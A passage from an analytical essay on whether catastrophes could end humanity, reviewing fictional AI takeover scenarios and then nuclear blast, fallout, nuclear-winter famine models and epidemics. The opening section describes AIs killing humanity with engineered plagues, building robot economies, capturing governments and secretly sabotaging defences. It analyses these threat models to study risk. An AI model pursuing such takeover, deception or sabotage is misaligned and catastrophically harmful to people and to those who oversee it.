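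PoignardAzur then granted that Clippy could kill all humans, given the story's other assumptions, but seriously doubted that it could survive afterwards, because it would have to spend years rebuilding mines, industry and power stations, at first using only the robots built before the attack. Gwern's point about electricity is fair, but it does little to answer this second objection, which is mostly about keeping machinery supplied and repaired.

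The AIs in the other scenarios avoid the problem by waiting to kill everyone. Sable chooses a disease that lets it decide whom to save. U3 vaccinates its recruits and puts them to work in factories it has stocked in advance, although a commenter on Clymer's post said that 3 percent of humanity couldn't maintain the industry an AI would need. Consensus-1 has a whole robot economy before it attacks, and waits longer than it has to because that improves its chances.

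Delay is also a risk for the AI, and the scenarios treat this risk unevenly. As long as the machines depend on people, people have something to bargain with and time to notice what is happening. U3 faces a desperate military response, and at first it seems to be losing. Consensus-1 faces almost none, because governments and the media are already under AI control when it attacks. Its American predecessor, Agent-5, had begun to win over officials in late 2027. *AI 2027* describes a quick extermination largely because it places the political struggle earlier in the story.

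### Does the ending depend on the details?

Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against treating stories as evidence, and in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, he and Soares write that the Sable story isn't a prediction. Each choice in it may be plausible, they say, but a path made of even a few such choices is very unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. In the book they compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program so much stronger than any human player that anyone can predict it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

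This is a good reason not to reject their conclusion just because one step in the story looks doubtful. Clymer's timetable, for example, has already failed, since his plague was due in mid-2026, and we can infer little from that about how a later attempt would end. (He had said he didn't expect progress to be so fast.) But the chess comparison assumes a contest in which winning is well defined and the stronger player has the pieces it needs. Stockfish can force checkmate without capturing every pawn. An AI could likewise defeat humanity and leave millions of people alive, as U3 does, so even a certain defeat would not imply extinction. The many paths also share some steps, so if the last survivors prove very hard to reach, that will be an obstacle on most of them.

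### Buterin's objection and Kokotajlo's reply

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the most detailed criticism of a scenario's last step. He set aside the disputes about when superhuman AI will arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default. He objected that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Such weak defences are hard to reconcile with the scenario's own forecast that medicine will have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

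Buterin argued that people with such medicine could also protect themselves against engineered diseases. He suggested that better air in buildings might reduce the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by another factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by another factor of 1.5. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, and he gave a range of perhaps 10 to 20. He thought this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. The figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well when the others are in place. His broader point, which doesn't depend on the figures, is that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put lamps, filters and sensors in people's buildings.

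Buterin argued that a biological attack by an AI might partly fail, and that this possibility could be enough to deter it. An AI that already holds a strong position has a lot to lose, and might not risk an attack that left many angry survivors. Its estimate of how many people would survive therefore affects whether it attacks. Buterin didn't claim that humanity would win. He accepted that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his measures wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thought drones couldn't deliver such a sudden and clean victory.

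He also stated that his argument holds only if local authorities not controlled by the leading AI run the defences, the AI cannot disable all the defences at once, and people want protection enough to build it. None of these conditions is met in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo linked to the essay on LessWrong the next day, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and conceded part of its point in the comments. His gut feeling was that real events would be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, and he could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive attack. He said he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the ending simple and short. The passage about drones and submarines is therefore brief partly because of that pressure, and his concession makes it harder to use as evidence that nobody would survive.

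He didn't accept that better defences would save humanity in his scenario. He agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack if a friendly AI and a rival company did the preparing. But by 2030 the only superintelligent systems in his scenario are hostile. These would design the protective equipment and could secretly make it fail. He thought a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. The AI researcher Abram Demski made a similar criticism, and added that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that humans can think of. This uses Clymer's "superintelligence of the gaps" as an argument, which may be true, but no list of defences could count as evidence against it.

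Others in the discussion doubted that six months would be decisive. Tom Davidson pointed out that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a defender slightly behind might still be in time. Lukas Finnveden replied that if all the leading systems were hostile, they would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. A commenter, GideonF, thought that one system might do better by siding with people against the rest. Both outcomes occur in some form in *Reign of Steel*.

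Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, wrote that people seldom build defences in advance, even when the technology exists. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the website for his book, is a little more hopeful. It says extra time could help if people used it to change course, for instance by requiring every DNA laboratory to check that it isn't making something known to be dangerous.

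Much of the disagreement between Buterin and Kokotajlo therefore concerns how many organisations will have advanced AI, and whether any of those systems will be on people's side. Kokotajlo wrote that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of one another throughout the period of fastest progress. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published by his own organisation, the AI Futures Project, observes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and imagines two rivals only a month behind the leader. Kokotajlo did not consider a close race enough, however. At least one of the companies would also need an AI that people could trust to defend them, and he thought the extra work of building one would set a company back by more than three months.

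## Calculations of blast, heat and fallout

Fiction rarely includes a calculation of how far the effects of nuclear weapons would reach, but physicists and government analysts have made many, mostly for wars between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Their results support the claim that some people would survive the direct effects, though the reasons differ for blast, heat and fallout.

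### What an explosion does

The US Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for the Senate, describes the explosion of a one-megaton bomb, which releases as much energy as a million tons of TNT. About 35 percent of the energy comes out as a flash of heat lasting roughly two seconds. In clear weather, the flash can cause third-degree burns up to 8 kilometres away. The blast wave follows seconds later. At 7 kilometres it adds 5 pounds per square inch (psi) to the normal air pressure, enough to destroy a typical house, and brings winds of about 255 kilometres an hour. The human body can withstand up to 30 psi, so most blast deaths happen when buildings collapse or the wind throws people into things. The explosion also emits nuclear radiation directly, but for large weapons this kills over a shorter distance than the blast or heat.

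Not everyone in the damaged area dies. In the study's example, a one-megaton bomb explodes at ground level in Detroit at night, without warning. It kills about 220,000 of the 4.3 million people in the metropolitan area and injures 420,000. Burns could add 1,000 to 190,000 deaths, depending on the weather and how many people are in the open.

A bomb's destructive area grows more slowly than its yield (the energy it releases) because the blast spreads through a volume of air, while a city lies on a surface. According to the American handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure is proportional to the cube root of the yield. The area is therefore proportional to the yield to the power of two thirds. A bomb eight times as powerful reaches twice as far and destroys four times the area. In a radio discussion printed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic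 Scientists* (1950), the physicist Hans Bethe said that a bomb a thousand times as powerful would destroy a hundred times the area.

Heat from very large bombs reaches farther than the blast rule would suggest. Frederick Seitz, another physicist in the discussion, estimated that the flash from such a bomb would cause severe burns at least thirty times as far away, or over about 900 times the area. The blast rule therefore understates what these bombs would do on a clear day.

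### The area that 12,000 warheads could devastate

If each of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads devastated 80 square kilometres, the total would be 960,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Tanzania. That is about 0.6 percent of the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land.

The figure of 80 square kilometres is probably too high for a typical warhead. The blast from one megaton falls to 5 psi at a radius of 7 kilometres, which gives an area of 154 square kilometres. By the cube-root rule, a warhead would need a yield of about 370 kilotons to do the same damage over 80 square kilometres. Arms Control Today's *Plan A* (2020) describes the bombs dropped on Japan as having a tenth of the yield of typical warheads now deployed. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, which suggests a typical yield of around 150 kilotons and an area of about 43 square kilometres.

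| Assumed yield of each warhead | Area per warhead | Area for 12,000 | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 43 km² | about 520,000 km² | 0.35 percent |
| 370 kilotons | 80 km² | 960,000 km² | 0.6 percent |
| 1 megaton | 154 km² | about 1.8 million km² | 1.2 percent |

All three rows assume that every warhead works, including those awaiting dismantlement, and that no two circles overlap. But they leave out fires that spread beyond the circles. In the Detroit example, fire eventually destroys about half the buildings in the next ring out, though the Office of Technology Assessment called that estimate extremely uncertain.

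The share of land is a very poor guide to the share of people killed, because people are concentrated in cities. If people were spread evenly across the world's land, 0.6 percent of it would contain about 50 million of them. In the Detroit example, about 320,000 people lived within 4.3 kilometres of the explosion, or 5,400 per square kilometre, which is roughly a hundred times today's world average. If all 960,000 square kilometres were that crowded, they would contain 5.2 billion people.

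This assumption is extreme, but it is closer than a war plan to what an attacker trying to exterminate humanity might attempt. It isn't a strict upper limit, since some cities are much denser than Detroit. Even so, about 3 billion people would be outside the devastated areas, and some of those inside would survive the explosions.

*Plan A* (Glaser 2022), a Princeton simulation of a war between Russia and NATO, shows the same concentration. In the war's European phase, the two sides use about 480 warheads against bases and troops, causing 2.6 million immediate casualties, or about 5,400 per warhead. Later, each side attacks the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres, using five to ten warheads on each. These attacks cause 85.3 million casualties (140,000 to 280,000 per warhead), 93 percent of the war's total.

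The simulated war kills 34.1 million people within hours, about 0.4 percent of the world's population, and injures 57.4 million. These totals exclude deaths from fallout. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the simulation isn't meant as a forecast.

### Fallout

An explosion high in the air produces little dangerous fallout nearby, but if the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil and debris and makes them radioactive. Some of this material falls back within minutes, mostly where the blast has already killed people. The wind carries much of the rest away in a long plume, so the danger at a given distance depends on the wind's direction. In the Detroit example, a wind from the south-west sends the plume into Canada, while a wind from the north-west drops enough fallout on Cleveland to cause acute radiation sickness in people who neither leave nor take shelter.

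Fallout is most dangerous when it is fresh, because the substances in it that give off the most intense radiation also decay fastest. The rest give off weaker radiation for longer. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the intensity falls by a factor of 10 after 7 hours, 100 after 49 hours and 1,000 after two weeks, or about tenfold for each sevenfold increase in time.

Suppose that one hour after an explosion, someone standing outdoors would receive 500 rem of radiation an hour. The rem is a unit of biological damage, and about 450 rem within a few days kills roughly half the people who receive it. The rate would fall to 50 rem an hour after 7 hours, 5 after two days and 0.5 after two weeks. Someone who spent the first hours outside would probably die, but someone who sheltered behind enough earth or concrete for two weeks could then go out for short periods.

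The area would still be unsafe to live in after two weeks. By peacetime standards, the outer part of the Detroit plume would take two or three years to become safe, and the inner part about ten. People in shelters would also need food, clean water and sanitation, and many would have no supplies stored. A dose of 50 rem causes no immediate illness, but it would eventually give between 0.4 and 2.5 percent of those exposed a fatal cancer. These effects would shorten many lives but would not come close to killing everyone.

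Distance protects people partly because fallout takes time to travel. Particles that rise into the stratosphere may stay there for years, and by the time they come down only the longer-lived substances still matter. Burr (2023), writing about secret American casualty estimates, quotes David Beckler, the executive director of President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee. In 1959 Beckler expected fallout from an all-out war to cause "enormous" numbers of casualties, but only a small portion of the total. He counted local fallout separately, along with blast, heat and fire, so he apparently meant fallout that had travelled around the world.

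### Casualty estimates for a large war

Estimates that include local fallout are much higher than Glaser's, though most date from the Cold War and assume larger weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed government studies of a Soviet attack on American cities, industry and military bases. Atomic Archive's *The OTA Study* puts the attack at 7,800 megatons and lists 250 cities among the targets. If today's 12,000 warheads averaged 150 kilotons, their combined yield would be 1,800 megatons.

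The table gives the number of Americans, in millions, who would die within 30 days, as the Office of Technology Assessment reported it.

| Government study | No special protection | People use nearby shelters | Cities evacuated beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 1977 | 155–165 | 110–145 | 40–55 |
| Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, 1978 | 122 | 100 | 20 |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | 105–131 | 76–85 | Not given |

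The studies estimate different numbers of deaths partly because they assume different numbers of ground-level explosions, and therefore different amounts of fallout. How well people are protected affects the estimates even more. In the 1978 study, evacuating the cities cuts deaths from 122 million to 20 million, although it is doubtful that a government could move so many people in time and then feed them.

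The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 35 to 77 percent of Americans and 20 to 40 percent of Soviets would die, depending on the assumptions. The Soviet share was lower mainly because more of the Soviet population lived in the countryside and American weapons would have produced less fallout. If 77 percent of Americans died, nearly 50 million would still be alive after 30 days.

The highest estimate comes from an American war plan. According to *335 Million Dead* (2019), a magazine article about the plan, an all-out attack in 1962 on the Soviet Union, China and their allies would have killed 335 million people within 72 hours, about 11 percent of the world's population at the time. This total is hard to reconcile with the article's figures for individual countries, which suggest something over 200 million. In China, the attack would have caused casualties among 53 percent of people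 in cities but only 16 percent of the whole population.

These figures describe attacks by states on their enemies. Most of the world's people survive in these calculations largely because nobody is targeting them, so the figures are less reassuring about an attacker that wanted to kill everyone. But the physical limits apply to any attacker, and the blast and ordinary fallout from existing warheads would still not reach a great many people.

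### The cobalt bomb

Ordinary fallout would lose most of its radioactivity before it reached Australia from the northern hemisphere, so for *On the Beach* Shute needed a weapon with longer-lasting fallout, which physicists had already imagined.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, took part in the same radio discussion as Bethe on 26 February 1950. Nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb, but Szilard warned that a country could design one to produce large amounts of long-lived radioactive dust, which would settle over the whole Earth during the following years and kill everyone. Such a weapon came to be known as a cobalt bomb, after the material most closely associated with the idea.

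Szilard asked who would want to kill everybody on Earth. He answered that a country losing a war might threaten to do so, and that its enemy might not dare to test the threat. He wasn't proposing that anyone build such a weapon. Another participant, Harrison Brown, remarked that it would then be easier to kill everyone in the world than just some people. Szilard agreed, because the wind would spread the dust across borders. With other methods, killing everyone would usually be harder, because the last survivors are the hardest to reach.

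David Lilienthal, who had recently chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, denounced the four scientists in the discussion as "oracles of annihilation" who spread hopelessness. Szilard pointed out that Lilienthal had called their statements frightening but had not called them false. He wrote that if a house was really on fire, it was wrong to hide it for fear of scaring the people inside.

James Arnold, a scientist at the University of Chicago, made a more technical objection. He thought a cobalt bomb might kill nearly everyone, but doubted that it would leave no survivors. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950), his reason was that the explosion would leave some areas relatively uncontaminated. Szilard had imagined dust covering the whole Earth, so they disagreed largely about how evenly it would fall. Newspaper readers could easily have missed Arnold's doubt, since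 one account of his work had the headline *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*.

The physicist W. H. Clark later reached a similar conclusion after considering several possible doomsday weapons. Time's *Fy for Doomsday* reports his view that enough people might survive in deep caves or underground shelters to begin again, "though it will be a close thing". They would need to stay sheltered for much longer than two weeks, because long-lived fallout fades slowly. Afterwards they would have to find food, possibly on contaminated farmland. RAND's analysts later considered this problem.

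Arnold and Clark give some reason to doubt that a cobalt bomb would kill everyone, but it is weaker than the reason to doubt that ordinary weapons would. Neither had a modern model of how dust moves through the atmosphere, and the press accounts don't include an estimate of the number of survivors, so "close" could mean 80 million or 8,000. A stronger reason for reassurance is that no country is known to have such an arsenal. For the same reason, we can learn little from the cobalt bomb about what existing weapons could do.

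Filmmakers took up the idea too. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American attack automatically sets off a Soviet doomsday machine that uses cobalt. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, proposes that several hundred thousand people live in deep mines for about a century, much like Clark's refuge in caves. *Beneath the Planet of the Apes* (1970) ends with a cobalt bomb destroying all life on Earth.

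### Deaths outside the calculations

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those analysts tried to estimate. Military planners counted blast damage because they could predict it, and often left out fire because it depended on the weather and the construction of buildings. The 30-day totals also omit later deaths from injuries and millions of cancer deaths over the following decades, some in countries that had stayed out of the war.

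Medical care would fail almost at once. In the Detroit example, about 5,000 hospital beds remain outside the area of significant damage, enough for about 1 percent of the injured. The whole United States could treat only 1,000 or 2,000 severe burn cases, and one bomb could cause more than 10,000. The Detroit example assumes that every other American city is intact and able to send help, but after a large war there might be nowhere to send the injured.

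The loss of industry and trade could kill people far from any explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment also studied a much smaller attack, in which ten Soviet missiles carrying many warheads hit American oil refineries. This attack would destroy 64 percent of the country's refining capacity and kill about 5 million people. A similar American attack would destroy 73 percent of Soviet refining capacity, and the study suggested that Soviet factory workers might have to work in the fields in place of tractors that had no fuel. Modern farming also needs fertiliser, spare parts and transport, and many countries import much of their food.

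After a large attack, survivors would have to restore production before their stocks ran out. The Office of Technology Assessment couldn't predict whether they would succeed. It thought millions more might starve or freeze during the first winter, but gave no estimate of how many. It also didn't account for nuclear winter, which could spread famine to countries that no warhead had hit.

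## Climate and crop models of nuclear winter

Atmospheric scientists proposed the theory of nuclear winter in the 1980s. It has six steps.

1. Nuclear explosions start large fires in cities.
2. The fires give off soot.
3. Some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where rain can't wash it out.
4. Winds spread the soot around the world, and it blocks sunlight.
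5. The land cools, and less rain falls.
6. Crops fail, and people starve.

Scientists know much more about how soot in the stratosphere would cool the land than about how the soot would get there or what people would do when the harvest failed. The US Congress ordered a review of the evidence, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its expert committee considered climate simulations fairly reliable, but found large gaps in knowledge about how cities burn, how ecosystems would respond to sudden cold, and how societies would react. These uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next, so a forecast of deaths is much less certain than a forecast of temperature. The committee ran no models of its own, and its remit excluded fallout.

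### How much soot would rise

Researchers measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. Most of the dispute concerns a small war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty bombs about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues calculated in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) that even this war would cool the world and reduce rainfall for years. Sunlight would heat the dark smoke, and the warmed air would carry it higher.

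*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) models a war that produces 5 Tg of soot. In the model, the amount of soot in the stratosphere took 8.7 years to fall to about 37 percent of its starting level, longer than in previous studies. Ozone over populated areas fell by 20 to 50 percent, which would expose people and crops to more ultraviolet light.

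Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reached a very different conclusion in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), where none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. They modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising smoke before the climate effects. The simulated fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than Mills's team had assumed, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. The cooling was much weaker, greatest in the far north, and statistically detectable only for the first five years.

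The Los Alamos group also ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot already between 9 and 13 kilometres up, and the model produced about as much cooling as the earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about the fires, not about how the climate responds to soot. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) reaches the same conclusion.

Robock's group made four main objections to the Los Alamos group's simulation. They said the simulated city contained too little fuel, the wind was too strong, the simulation ended too early, after 40 minutes, and it left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which would lift the smoke further. These choices could prevent a firestorm, in which many fires merge and send up a powerful column of hot air. The Los Alamos group answered the objections in *Reply to Comment by Robock et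 al*.

The Los Alamos group replied that its surface wind, 2.4 metres per second, was slow enough for a firestorm, but accepted that cloud heat needed more work. It also ran new simulations with more fuel. In one, total soot rose to about 24 Tg, but only about 1.5 Tg reached the stratosphere, roughly 6 percent and much the same share as before. Adding fuel therefore reduced the difference between the two groups' results but did not eliminate it.

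*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) presents a third set of simulations, with results between those of the other two. The climate effects lasted about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in some earlier work, and depended heavily on the fuel and the composition of the smoke. According to ZME Science, fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires confined to suburbs would cause little or no cooling.

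Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, then stayed there for months, so the lifting that Robock's group relies on does happen. But those fires put at most about 0.02 Tg of soot there, about 1/250 of what the small war is supposed to produce. The Los Alamos group thinks that forest fires and volcanoes support its conclusion.

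Past city fires are a poor guide too, because building materials and fire safety have changed. The National Academies committee couldn't say whether the blast would mostly put out flames or leave smouldering rubble that later caught fire, and it listed the amount of soot that rain would remove as a major unknown. It recommended that different groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported a call at the report's launch for more attention to the range of possible outcomes and less to extreme cases.

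### Cooling after a large war

The standard extreme case is a war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (2007), Robock and two colleagues simulated this case over ten years with a NASA climate model. The model included a full ocean, which stores heat and slows the cooling.

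*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, by the physicist Tegmark (2015), describes climate simulations in which the first two summers were about 20°C colder than normal in much of the main farmland of the United States, Europe, Russia and China. Parts of Russia were 35°C colder. A decade later, about half the cooling remained. Near the equator, where summers are normally warmer, temperatures fell by only about 5°C.

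*Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with a newer model that reached 140 kilometres above the ground. The model also let soot particles stick together into larger clumps, which fall out of the air sooner. The soot didn't last as long, but the Earth's average surface temperature still fell by more than 8°C. During the last ice age, it was about 5°C lower than today. An earlier conference summary, *New Nuclear Winter Simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model 4* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2018), reported slightly less cooling than in the older model, but summer temperatures in farmland in the middle of the continents still stayed below freezing.

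The agreement between the two models is good evidence that 150 Tg of soot would cause a nuclear winter. Both teams assumed that amount, so their results are not evidence that a war would produce it. The teams were also not independent, since Robock worked on both studies.

The food study described below links 150 Tg of soot to 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, exploding over targets in seven countries. The largest war that the National Academies committee considered plausible involves 2,000 warheads, because the committee assumed that each country would hold back about half its stockpile. The committee also wanted future studies to include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. The 150 Tg case therefore looks pessimistic as a forecast. This makes it a useful test of the claim that some people would survive, since less soot should leave more people alive.

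### From failed harvests to famine

In 2022, a team led by scientists at Rutgers University estimated how six amounts of soot would affect the world's food supply. They fed the temperature, rainfall and sunlight from a climate model into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and used ocean temperatures and plankton growth to estimate the fish catch. They then extended the results to other crops and livestock, country by country.

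With 5 Tg of soot, the four crops produced 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years. With 47 Tg, the loss reached 50 percent. With 150 Tg, the average temperature over farmland fell by as much as 14.8°C, and crop production was about 90 percent lower three to four years after the war. The fish catch fell less than the harvest but couldn't make up the difference, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 percent of the calories people eat.

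To estimate deaths from calories, the team assumed that international trade in food stops, people use up all stored food in the first year, and half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people. They also assumed that each country gives some of its people 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to survive, and the rest nothing. The table shows how many of the 2010 population of 6.7 billion would be without food at the end of the second year.

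| Soot | Warheads | People without food | People with food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 926 million | 5.8 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

The often-repeated estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people comes from the largest case. In that case, about 1.4 billion people would have food, or around a billion after subtracting the people the explosions would kill. Even the lower figure is about 250,000 times the working threshold of 4,000.

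The harvest limits how many people can eat. If farms now produce no more than they did in 2010, the same war would cause more deaths in today's population of 8.2 billion but leave no more survivors.

How people share the food matters even more. In 2010 the world's food supply was 2,855 kilocalories per person per day, and in the largest case it falls by 77 percent. Equal shares would give everyone at most about 650 kilocalories, so everyone would eventually starve. The 1.4 billion survive in the calculation because it assumes that their countries feed them and let other people die. Governments might not manage this, and few would try it openly, but food is usually shared unequally in real famines anyway, because some people live on farms and others have money or weapons.

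The count also stops at the end of the second year. Crops do worst in the third and fourth years, and the cold lasts for more than ten, so some people who were still eating when the count stopped would probably die later. On the other hand, the team didn't subtract people killed in the war from the number who needed food, and didn't account for farmers switching to hardier crops.

Other omissions make the result too optimistic. The team left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, damage from ultraviolet light, the loss of pollinating insects and sudden killing frosts, and it assumed unlimited water for irrigated fields. It also used only one climate simulation for each amount of soot above 5 Tg. The figure of 5 billion is therefore better read as a rough guide to the scale of the famine than as a death toll.

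### Where people could still eat

Losses vary widely between countries. With 150 Tg of soot and no change in how people use livestock, the food supply falls by about 99 percent in China, Russia and the United States, but by 67 percent in India. Hot countries can cool by several degrees and still grow some food, while northern countries lose their whole growing season. A 99.5 percent loss, the figure for China, would in theory still leave enough food for several million people if nobody else ate any of it. But crop models aren't that precise, and the true harvest might be zero.

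Australia does best. Without trade, wheat would provide almost half of Australians' calories, and spring wheat there would grow about as well as before or better in the cold. This result depends on one crop and on a model that doesn't include killing frosts. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risk in New Zealand, looked for island countries that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2022), they judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient. Vanuatu, the least populous of these, has more than 300,000 people. They found that New Zealand could feed itself but had weak points in its energy supply and couldn't make some essential parts. They thought its society might break down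 quickly if it hadn't prepared.

Refugees could also overwhelm a refuge. The Rutgers-led team expected people from Asia and elsewhere to head for Australia and New Zealand. Distance and a lack of fuel would keep many of them away, but would also prevent the two countries from importing what they needed. For the species to survive, though, a refuge only has to keep a few thousand people fed until the sunlight returns, even if it doesn't remain a prosperous modern country.

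Feeding 4,000 people 1,911 kilocalories a day for ten years would take about 8,200 tonnes of grain, at roughly 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram. An ordinary grain ship can carry more than that, so a famine that kills billions could still spare a group that happened to control a port or a large store of grain. The survivors would also need other nutrients, and they would have to keep the grain dry and stop hungrier people from taking it.

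Farmers could also adapt by planting varieties that tolerate cold, building greenhouses, or moving crops to where the new climate suits them, such as from the middle of a continent towards the tropics. Moving crops would take seed, cleared land and people who knew how to grow them, all within a year or two. Seaweed, mushrooms, insects and protein from bacteria need little or no farmland, and some need no sunlight. The Rutgers-led team left all of these out of its estimates. It thought they could save many lives, but doubted that people could make all the changes in time for the second year.

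### Starr and Ladish on extinction

The idea that nuclear winter could cause human extinction is as old as the research on it. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory, held this view. Sagan (1983) complained that some policymakers dismissed such warnings as alarmist, and that people had called *On the Beach* disreputable for stressing the same theme.

Steven Starr, a senior scientist at Physicians for Social Responsibility, called nuclear arsenals a "self-destruct mechanism for the human race" in *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. He wrote that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia would block up to 70 percent of sunlight in the northern hemisphere and 35 percent in the southern. Temperatures in the central farmland of North America and Eurasia would drop below freezing every day for one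 to three years, and growing seasons would disappear for about a decade. He wrote that most people and large animals would starve.

That phrase overstates Starr's evidence, which supports the claim that most people would die. He conceded that extinction was debatable. He asked whether the few survivors could live in a radioactive and toxic environment, but didn't try to answer because he thought the academic debate couldn't be won and distracted from the danger. By his own figures, the southern hemisphere would also keep about two thirds of its sunlight.

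*Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, by Jeffrey Ladish, considers a war in which the major powers use their entire arsenals, and puts the chance of extinction below 1 percent. Luke Oman, who worked on the 2007 study with Robock, thought the chance was far lower, even with 150 Tg of soot.

Ladish accepted that most people would probably starve in a severe nuclear winter. But he thought some farming would continue near the equator, and that small groups would seize and guard stores of food. These stores might not last the whole winter, but they would give the groups time to find other sources. He also pointed out that people lived in a very wide range of climates even in prehistoric times.

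He then gave two reasons to expect a milder winter. The first was that he found the Los Alamos group more convincing than Robock's, and he noted that most of the published work predicting a severe winter came from one small set of researchers. The Los Alamos group hadn't simulated a full-scale war, however, so he had to extrapolate from its results for India and Pakistan. The second was that military planners know about nuclear winter and can avoid hitting cities, though an attacker trying to kill everyone would have no reason to avoid them.

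Starr and Ladish disagree less than their titles suggest, since both expect a severe nuclear winter to kill most people. They differ mainly over whether the rest would survive, and Ladish has the better argument. Extinction would require every refuge to fail, including those with farmland, fish and stored grain. Their failures would be correlated, because all of them would face the same cold and loss of trade. Even so, the largest simulated famine leaves far too many people with food for Starr's evidence to support a prediction of extinction.

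### Whether survivors could recover

Climate and crop models can estimate a harvest and the number of people it could feed. They aren't designed to predict whether hungry people would cooperate, whether disease would spread through refugee camps, or whether a community of a few thousand would still exist in fifty years. They also don't include an enemy that attacks survivors' refuges.

In her analysis of civilizational collapse, Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes of increasing severity. In the mildest, half of humanity dies but buildings and machines remain intact. In a worse case, 90 percent die, infrastructure is damaged, and the climate changes. In the worst, 99.99 percent die, which would leave about 820,000 people today. She thought none of these was likely to lead fairly directly to extinction, but she was less confident about the deadlier ones.

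She reasoned partly that a sudden catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave 10,000 times as much food, clothing and tools for each survivor, minus whatever it destroyed. Survivors could live on these stocks while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. They would also be scattered among many groups, and the species would continue if even one group learned in time.

Nuclear winter is a hard case for this argument because starvation is slow, and people who die of hunger in the second year would already have eaten most of the food that a plague would have left for survivors. The survivors would still inherit tools, metal, books and buildings, but they might have to begin farming in poor light, with little seed and few animals. Their best chance would be in places such as Australia or parts of the tropics, where farming had never stopped and people wouldn't need to relearn it.

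Rebuilding industry is less certain than restoring the population. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people who lost it would eventually start again. The industrial revolution began only once, and it relied on easily reached coal and ores, many of which people have since used up. Survivors could recycle metal from the ruins and would already know that machines were possible. But if recovery took thousands of years, they would have little protection during that time from an epidemic, another famine or a large asteroid.

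## The record of epidemics and chemical weapons

Many epidemics and several years of gas warfare have occurred, unlike nuclear winter, so historians can estimate what disease and poison did to real populations. The estimates for epidemics are less precise than they look, because nobody had counted the people of medieval Europe or the Americas beforehand, and many deaths went unrecorded even in the 1918 influenza pandemic.

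### How many people the worst epidemics killed

The Black Death, which swept Europe between 1347 and 1352, was an epidemic of plague, a bacterial disease of rodents that also infects people. Historians often estimate that it killed about 50 million people, or half of all Europeans. Other estimates are much lower. *The Natural and Clinical History of Plague* cites a death toll of a quarter of the population in one place, and both 25 million and more than 50 million deaths in another.

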